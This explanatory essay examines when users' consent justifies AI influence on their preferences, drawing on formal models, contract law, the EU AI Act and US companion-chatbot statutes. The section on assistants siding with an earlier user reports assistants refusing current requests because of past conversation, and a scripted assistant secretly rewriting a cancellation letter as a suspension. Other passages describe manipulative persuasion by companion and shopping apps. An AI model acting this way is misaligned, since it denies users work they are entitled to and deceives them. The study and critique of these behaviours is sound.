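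Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. With real-time reward, Owen's total is −45 after 90 nights and doesn't recover to zero until night 120, so a system that planned only 90 nights ahead would have no incentive to build the habit. But Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait brings immediate reward and reduces trust later, so a shorter planning horizon strengthens the incentive to use it.

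They also observe that the same mathematics in an example can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. A designer using the formal model has to state whose judgment counts, but the model can't provide the reason for that choice.

### A limit on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose to limit how much. One of their constraints, bounded influence, compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy, *π*, with their expected preferences under some comparison policy, *π*₀. The divergence at time *t* is

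Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[*θ*ₜ under *π*], E[*θ*ₜ under *π*₀]),

where *d* is a measure of distance. The system must keep the sum of these divergences within a total budget, *B*, and each one within a cap, *δ*.

We can use Owen's rating as a simple stand-in for his preferences and measure it at the end of each month. Suppose the budget is 12 and the cap is 4.

| Comparison policy | Largest monthly divergence | Total over six months | Within the limits? |
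|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 5 | 17.5 | No |
| Plain version of the app | 3 | 10.5 | Yes |

Owen is the same in every row. Whether the company passes depends on the comparison it chooses, and it could do better still by comparing itself with a pushier rival. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the choice open. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also warn that using no intervention as the comparison is inadequate when someone's existing habits do harm, as in addiction. Under that comparison, an assistant could break the limit by helping a heavy drinker lose the taste for alcohol.

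The formula has two further gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits only how far a person is from the comparison at any one time. An app that moved Owen three points on the first night would stay within a cap of 4. The measure also compares expected preferences, so if a company estimated divergence from the average user, it would find none in an app that made half its users three points keener and the other half three points less keen.

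Still, the measure can limit how much of a user's later approval the system may have produced, which the approval itself can't do. Since even a small influence can lack permission, a company would do better to use the measure to decide when to ask users again than to justify influencing them. It has good reason to ask again when users have moved far from the comparison group.

### Withdrawing and renewing consent

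European data-protection law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time and requires companies to make withdrawing as easy as consenting. A company can meet that standard for its persuasion features with one switch. Suppose Owen decides on a Sunday to go back to ten minutes a night and turns the features off. On Monday at nine he opens the app without prompting and stays until midnight. His withdrawal was effective, because the company no longer has his permission. But the habit remains, and his use of the app on Monday is even weaker evidence of what he permits than his use was before.

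A company can measure how much its features weaken users' ability to leave. Suppose it randomly gives 1,000 new users the routine-building features and another 1,000 the plain version. Six months later, 300 people in each group try to cut down. In the plain group 180 succeed, but only 60 do in the group with the features. The features probably left about 120 people unable to cut down when they tried. This loss of ability is different from the money or stored history someone might lose by leaving, and the company can't fix it with a refund.

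People can consent to an arrangement that is hard to leave, just as adults may take up habits they know will be hard to break. But when being able to withdraw later protects users less, their first acceptance matters more, so the company should tell new users about those 120 people before they agree.

Asking for consent again at intervals offers some protection. The European Data Protection Board recommends it, though the law sets no expiry date for consent. A renewed request would at least reveal that Owen's ten minutes had become three hours. But Carroll and colleagues note that someone a system has already changed, like Bob, may ask to stay that way, even if designers regularly ask people for their preferences again.

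The company can reduce this problem by asking earlier. After six months the man's rating is +4, but when his use first passes an hour a night, perhaps in the second month, it is only about 0 and he may still be undecided. The company could also suspend the features for a few weeks before asking, and remind him that he originally planned on ten minutes.

The earlier Owen could consent to the changes that the company described to him. The later Owen can decide what happens next, but his renewed consent doesn't cover the months before he gave it.

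### Ulysses contracts

People sometimes want an earlier decision to override a later one. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and orders them to ignore his pleas for release. Psychiatrists use the term "Ulysses contract" for an agreement in which a patient with a recurring illness authorizes doctors in advance to treat them even if they refuse when ill.

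Pettigrew gives an everyday example. He would like to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want thirty. Afterward he will wish he had stopped at five. An app that logs him off after five minutes gets him what he wants both before he logs on and afterward.

The case for holding someone to an instruction is strongest when, as here, the change of mind is brief and predictable, and the person made the arrangement because of it. Ignoring the instruction would mean ignoring a decision about exactly this situation. But the app works by removing an option that the later self would have chosen, so if autonomy belongs to each self separately, the later self loses some of it. Pettigrew also doubts that the "dead hand of the past" should have so much control, since someone who always kept to old plans could never act on new values.

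Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that weaker psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves can reduce how far past commitments bind. On this view, an instruction from last night has more authority than one from ten years ago. But Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He makes his wife promise to hold him to this plan if his ideals fade. In middle age he asks her not to, but she may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise. If earlier and later selves are that distinct, the later self may have no authority to cancel a promise made to the earlier one.

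Carroll and colleagues raise the question for AI with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If she does this on the first evening, the assistant has good reason to refuse, because she asked for help with just this kind of moment. If she does it two years later, when she has recovered, refusing would be absurd. Her instruction had no end date, and the assistant can't easily tell a craving from a considered change of mind. A reasonable compromise is to let her cancel the rule but have the cancellation take effect the next day.

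Daniel asks an assistant to pressure him into quitting cigarettes for thirty days. On day 12, he begs it to stop pressuring him. He agreed to pressure and exaggeration but never told the assistant to ignore a request to stop, so he made no Ulysses contract, and the assistant should stop. If he had said, "Keep going for a day after I tell you to stop," it could continue for that day, unless he reported something he hadn't foreseen, such as chest pain.

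Who proposes the contract also matters. Owen can sensibly ask the app to lock him out after ten o'clock. But if the company asks him in March to promise not to switch off its features before September, it is using the same kind of commitment to keep its influence over him even if he changes his mind. A company that profits from the restriction is poorly placed to decide whether Owen's earlier or later wishes should count.

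### Assistants that side with an earlier user

Some assistants hold users to their earlier wishes without the users' authorization. They build up an understanding of a user over many exchanges, then let it override what the user now asks. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this relational schema lock-in.

In one public report that Yang collected, a user asked for one last image prompt. The assistant listed the user's earlier "final" attempts that day, called the requests procrastination and refused. In another case, a programmer starting a project told an assistant not to write complete code, in order to learn the architecture unaided. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Both assistants refused because of the user's earlier requests, but only the programmer had asked the assistant to refuse.

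Yang tested six models with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. After ten rounds of conversation about the decision, the executive changed direction and asked for a letter or announcement to carry out the new plan. The models delivered it in 197 of 270 runs, ranging from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130. So the earlier conversation caused the resistance, at least in those models. Newer models may behave differently.

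An assistant that secretly alters what a user asked for may be more dangerous than one that openly refuses. In an experiment with 360 people, participants worked with a scripted assistant to promote an imaginary investment, then decided to withdraw and asked it for a cancellation letter. When the assistant complied, 88.3 percent sent the letter. For another group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't tell participants about the change. Of these participants, 75 percent sent the suspension and only 11.7 percent sent a real cancellation. This group was no more likely than the first to feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds.

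Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 then said they wanted suspension. An assistant's maker could cite them as satisfied users. But 26 of 60 people changed their minds even when the assistant obeyed, compared with 42 of 60 who got the altered letter, so the alteration may account for about 16 of the 42 reversals. Yang asked people about their intentions only after they had acted, so we can't tell whether they noticed the change and accepted it or adjusted their wishes to fit what they had done.

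Asking permission to give an opinion avoids the deception, but fewer participants sent a letter, only 60.7 percent, when the assistant first asked whether they wanted to hear its view. Part of that drop may reflect honest second thoughts, since most of them chose to listen, and listeners more often came to prefer suspension. Yang suggests asking only when the stakes are high enough. In other cases, an assistant can write the letter the user asked for and keep its doubts out of the text. In the test about the employee, GPT-5.5 delivered every letter, though it altered nine of them, and gave its opinion of the decision whenever the executive asked.

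## What to do when the acceptance does not count

A company that learns its users never validly consented should usually begin by pausing the influence. It can then ask for consent again, change its terms, weaken the influence, justify it on some other ground, or stop for good. It makes sense to consider these options in that order, because the earlier ones let people who want the influence keep it.

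When the company asked badly, the natural remedy is to ask again. For example, if shoppers missed an email about a persuasion feature, the company can ask them plainly on a separate screen and treat no answer as a no. A new yes doesn't cover the months before it, so the company may still owe users something for that period.

Asking again achieves little if users understood the first request and accepted because they would lose something by refusing. Ines would accept her AI coach again for the same $140. Her platform has to change the terms first, for instance by paying drivers the same rate with or without the coach.

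Weakening the influence helps when the company has gone further than users would allow. A companion app can keep its conversations but remove the pleas to stay after a user says goodbye. A shopping assistant can replace a countdown timer with an honest argument, which may not need permission.

Some influence is justified without consent. For example, hardly anyone thinks an AI companion should ask permission before urging a suicidal user to call a crisis line. But a company deserves some suspicion if it looks for another justification only after its claim of consent has failed. Miola voted against letting Tools for Humanity switch justifications in this way while the Brazilian authority was still investigating.

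A company should stop the influence when almost no users would accept it if it were described honestly, or when the law forbids it. If a few users do want the influence, they will lose it, though the company can often offer it to them separately.

### Void consent and consent the user may cancel

People may already have bought things or signed contracts under the AI's influence. Lawyers distinguish between a void contract, which never had any legal effect, and a voidable one, which stands unless the wronged party cancels it.

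Suppose Nadia's shopping assistant has learned from months of data that she feels guilty about her weight on Sunday evenings. It shows her treadmills only then, and eventually she buys one for $900. Everything it tells her is true, and she never notices the timing.

Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, calls this kind of influence computational manipulation, in which an AI system uses data about a person to find a motive for buying and strengthen it without the person noticing. Faraoni concluded that neither English nor Italian contract law would help someone like Nadia. Both have rules against deception, pressure and taking advantage of incapacity, but treat a buyer's motive as irrelevant. This was reasonable when a seller could hardly learn so much about a buyer's mind without the buyer knowing. Faraoni thinks courts should now examine how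 the motive arose.

He then considers whether the contract should be voidable or void. If it is voidable, Nadia can keep the treadmill if she likes it, and this is the usual remedy in both legal systems when one party takes advantage of another. But she may never discover the manipulation, and if she does, her wish to keep the treadmill may also result from it. If the contract is void, her later approval can't make it valid, but either side can generally ask a court to declare a contract void, so the shop could use its own manipulation to get out of a sale it regrets.

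Faraoni therefore proposes an intermediate category called "para-void." Only the manipulated person could ask a court to declare that the contract never existed. She could do so even if an innocent third party had since acquired rights under it, whereas such rights can prevent someone from canceling a voidable contract. For example, if Nadia had traded in an old exercise bike and the shop had resold it, she could still undo the deal.

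To make this workable, Faraoni would shift the burden of proof. If a company's privacy policy mentions personalization and cognitive profiling, a court would presume that the company used computational manipulation and that the customer's consent was defective. The company could rebut that presumption by opening its systems and records to the court. He thinks the risk of losing such contracts would deter companies more than a fine, which they can budget for.

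The proposal deals well with the shop that wants to escape its own sale. It does less about Nadia's altered judgment, because only she can decide to go to court, and she won't if she is happy with the treadmill. Faraoni suggests that another AI might one day tell people when a system has manipulated them. His presumption also seems too broad if courts apply it to any policy that mentions tailoring offers to customers. A better trigger would be evidence that the system timed its offers using moods or weaknesses it had inferred.

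The distinction between void and voidable is also useful for permissions. If a user never knew about a persuasion feature, she gave no consent, so there is nothing for her to cancel. The company wronged her whether or not she complains. If she said yes after a misleading explanation, she did make a choice, so it is often better to tell her the truth and let her decide whether to keep the arrangement.

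### Better consent for graver influence

A company that asks again needs to know what standard the new consent must meet. On the sliding-scale view, the standard rises with the stakes. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a version of this view for patients in *Deciding for Others* (1989). A mildly confused patient might be competent to accept a safe and effective treatment but not to refuse a lifesaving operation. Miller and Wertheimer similarly accept more misunderstanding in low-risk trials.

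One can put the idea in rough numbers. Let *p* be the share of recorded acceptances that are real, *h* the harm to someone who did not really consent, and *L* the average harm that a company may risk for each acceptance it records. The company's evidence is good enough if

(1 − *p*)*h* ≤ *L*, which means *p* ≥ 1 − *L*/*h*.

Suppose *L* is $1. Dismissing an unwanted daily reminder for ten seconds a day takes half an hour over six months, which is worth $10 at $20 an hour. At least 90 percent of the acceptances must then be real. If the influence could cost an unwilling user $500, at least 99.8 percent must be real, which an ordinary tick box is very unlikely to achieve. If the same user can undo the damage within a month and lose at most $20, 95 percent is enough. A company can therefore meet the standard by asking more carefully or by making its influence easier to reverse.

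The main objection is that the scale hides paternalism, or interference with people for their own good. An official who dislikes companion apps may have no power to ban adults from using them, but she can call the stakes high and demand ever stronger proof of consent until nobody qualifies. The medical version can look especially suspicious because the same patient may count as competent if she agrees with her doctor and incompetent if she refuses.

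One reply uses Joel Feinberg's distinction between hard and soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). A hard paternalist stops people from taking risks even when they have freely chosen them. A soft paternalist interferes only when the choice is not voluntary enough to be the person's own, or just long enough to find out whether it is. In John Stuart Mill's classic example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A passerby may grab him, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. Feinberg accepted that a choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is more serious or harder to reverse.

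On this view, a demanding standard is legitimate only if people can meet it. If a user can explain how a persuasive AI companion is likely to affect her evenings, waits a week and still wants it, her consent should count. An official who then adds another test has become a hard paternalist. The scale is also less troubling for AI influence than for surgery, because a user who refuses to be persuaded doesn't have to prove anything.

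Feinberg's reply doesn't remove every value judgment. Someone still has to set *L* and decide whether three hours a night with a chatbot is a harm. A company that profits from a low estimate shouldn't make these judgments alone.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Some legal limits apply even when a user has agreed. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

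- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The result causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

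A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban has no exception for people who consented, but a newer ban in the same article, which took effect on December 2, 2026, does. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the newer ban, which forbids AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

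Consent can still affect whether an influence counts as manipulation. In the European Commission's example, an app that teaches a language with subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely choose it. Awareness alone is not enough, though, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. If an app's emotional pressure overwhelms a user and seriously harms her, her having ticked a box labeled "emotional pressure" is not a defense.

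A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the general ban on manipulation, it requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but the authorities don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says being over-indebted may count as a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness does not, since anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may fall under the general ban.

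Harm is more likely to be significant if it is severe, lasting, hard to reverse or widespread, or if it affects vulnerable people. The Commission's guidance therefore resembles a sliding scale, with a cutoff beyond which the user's acceptance no longer helps the company. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking stays below that cutoff, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit is large.

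Critics doubt that the ban will cover much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that it does not cover chatbot answers that mislead people without being false, and that the word "purposefully" seems to require proof of a manipulative purpose. The European Commission's guidance partly addresses these concerns by applying the ban to systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, and by citing European case law on how accurate information can mislead. But the guidance is not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with it.

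The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) predicts that such harm will be hard to prove for chatbots, even though it may build up over time. Faraoni objects that the ban leaves people unprotected when manipulation does only modest harm. The ban would almost certainly not cover Nadia's treadmill.

### American laws on companion chatbots

New York, California and Connecticut require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. New York's statute (reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025) came first, followed by the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). None of the three has a provision that lets users waive these protections.

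| | New York | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companion rules apply from | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| When adults must learn that the companion is not human | Once a day and every three hours of continued use | If a reasonable person would be misled | If a reasonable person would be misled, by a permanent notice or once a day and every three hours |
| Extra rules for minors | None | Break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content | Hourly notices unless a permanent one is visible, and limits on sexual content and manipulation |
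| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general |

Connecticut's rules for minors come closest to addressing the problems of consent. From January, companies must take measures to stop companions from using certain manipulative techniques to prolong conversations with users under eighteen. These include excessive praise, pretending to feel lonely or abandoned when a minor wants to leave, and suggesting that a purchase is necessary to keep the relationship going. Hanna's companion begs her to stay in much the same way, but she is an adult, and none of the three laws forbids this.

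The California Senate Judiciary Committee examined an earlier version of the bill that would have required reasonable steps to stop AI companions from providing certain rewards. The enacted law does not require this.

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has also barred companies from charging a consumer for an AI subscription, or renewing one, until the company has disclosed the key terms and the consumer has accepted them, both in writing. But accepting those terms doesn't permit every kind of influence.

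### Relying on limits instead of consent

A limit protects people who never read requests, and a company can't avoid it by designing a more persuasive pop-up. It also works when the influence has changed the person who would have to object. Owen now likes his three hours a night, so he is unlikely to complain, but an inspector can still check whether his companion's messages break a rule. Companies also have less to fear from giving up a profitable tactic if their rivals must give it up too.

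But limits apply to everyone, including people who understand an influence and want it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that Connecticut's definition of a companion seems to cover every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers. Because developers can't easily prevent every forbidden reply, the law may in effect ban chatbots for anyone under eighteen. California's governor vetoed a bill with a narrower definition over a similar concern. The warning may overstate the danger in Connecticut, since the law requires measures that meet or exceed industry standards, not perfect results. Still, a cautious company might find it easier to exclude teenagers.

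State laws may not last, either. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 federal executive order that directed the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The case for legal limits is strongest when the harm is serious, few informed people would want the influence, and an inspector can recognize the tactic without knowing what anyone was thinking. An AI that pretends to be heartbroken to influence a fourteen-year-old meets all three conditions. Consent remains the better safeguard for timed reminders to an adult, which don't meet them all. In either case, a company may obey the law and still lack its users' permission.

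### A full case: the budgeting assistant

Suppose a company sells a budgeting assistant for $12 a month to 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom are deep in debt. On March 1 it turns on a daily message for everyone that reminds them to check their budgets, to build a habit, and recommends savings accounts from companies that pay for the promotion. The company announces the message in an email headed "Better mornings start here" and puts an off switch in the settings.

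In April the company offers the indebted users a lower fee of $4 a month if they tick a box that lets the assistant persuade them to take a partner's loan. It earns $150 for each loan. In September a reviewer compares the company's records with a survey of users.

| Acceptance | The company's evidence | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the daily message on | 500 of 10,000 users opted out (5%) | 25% of the 9,500 silent users knew they could turn it off |
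| Taking the discount | 1,400 of 2,000 indebted users ticked the box (70%) | 500 of them took a loan, and 300 of those regret it (60%) |
| Continuing to use the message | 7,600 of the 9,500 open it most days (80%) | 20% of these regular users know what it is for and how to stop it |

Silence is not valid consent here. At most 2,375 of the silent users could have consented, and probably far fewer did, because the email never explained that doing nothing by a certain date would count as a yes. Silence would count as consent to the reminder if about 90 percent of the silent users had known this and had an easy way to refuse, which is the standard calculated above for a reminder that costs an unwilling user $10. The sponsored recommendations would need better evidence, since following a bad one could cost a user far more.

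The discount is harder to judge. Someone who refuses it pays $12, as before, so the company is making an offer, not a threat. For most of these users, losing $8 a month is unwelcome but bearable, and they could keep a budget without the assistant. The reviewer also finds no sign that the discount made people careless. The trouble is that 240 of the 300 people with regrets thought the loan would cost less than their credit card because its interest rate was lower.

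A typical borrower owes $6,000 on a card at 22 percent interest and pays $220 a month. She would clear the debt in 39 months and pay about $8,390 in all. The partner's loan charges 15 percent and lowers her monthly payment to $127, but it runs for 72 months and costs about $9,130 in all. The company showed her the rate and the monthly payment but not the total, so she did not see that the loan would cost her about $740 more. The discount would save her only $576, even if she kept it for all six years.

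Her acceptance of the discount is therefore not valid consent to this persuasion, because she did not know that the company would steer her toward a more expensive debt. If the loan lasted 56 months or less, it would cost no more than the card, and her belief would be true. Miller and Wertheimer would probably accept her consent in that case, because her limited understanding would no longer keep her from seeing a serious disadvantage, though the company should still disclose its $150 fee.

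Even if the company improved the screen, it would be unwise to rely on the ticked boxes in the European Union. The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets poor people in financial trouble with advertisements for predatory financial products. An authority would still have to decide whether the assistant distorts borrowers' behavior and whether losing $740 is significant harm to someone already in debt. Connecticut's companion rules wouldn't apply because they exclude chatbots that are used only for financial services and aren't marketed as companions.

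Continued use is not valid consent to the daily message either, and a higher rate of use would not change that. It would be valid consent if 90 percent of regular users, instead of 20 percent, knew what the message was for and how to stop it, and understood that continued use counts as agreement.

To find out what users want, the reviewer explains the message to 600 regular users and runs the same kind of trial suggested for Hanna's app. Afterward, 420 (70 percent) choose to keep the reminder, but only 90 (15 percent) choose to keep the sponsored recommendations. These users have now consented to what they chose. The results also suggest that daily use was a fair guide to whether people approved of the reminder, but a very poor one for the recommendations.

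The company can reasonably leave the reminder on for the week or two it takes to ask everyone else, because it has little downside and most people seem to want it. It should switch off the recommendations for anyone who hasn't chosen them and stop promoting the loan until its partner offers a shorter one. Indebted users should keep the $4 fee for as long as the company promised it, whether or not they agree to any persuasion.

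The existing loans need a different remedy. Declaring them all void could hurt the 200 borrowers who have no regrets, some of whom could not afford $220 a month. Faraoni's proposal would let only the borrowers cancel, and they could do so even after the partner had sold their loans to an investor. But a borrower who cancelled would have to return the $6,000, so the right is of limited use to someone who has spent the money paying off her card. She would do better if the company paid the extra $740. For the 300 borrowers with regrets, that would come to $222,000, almost three times the $75,000 the company earned from all 500 loans.
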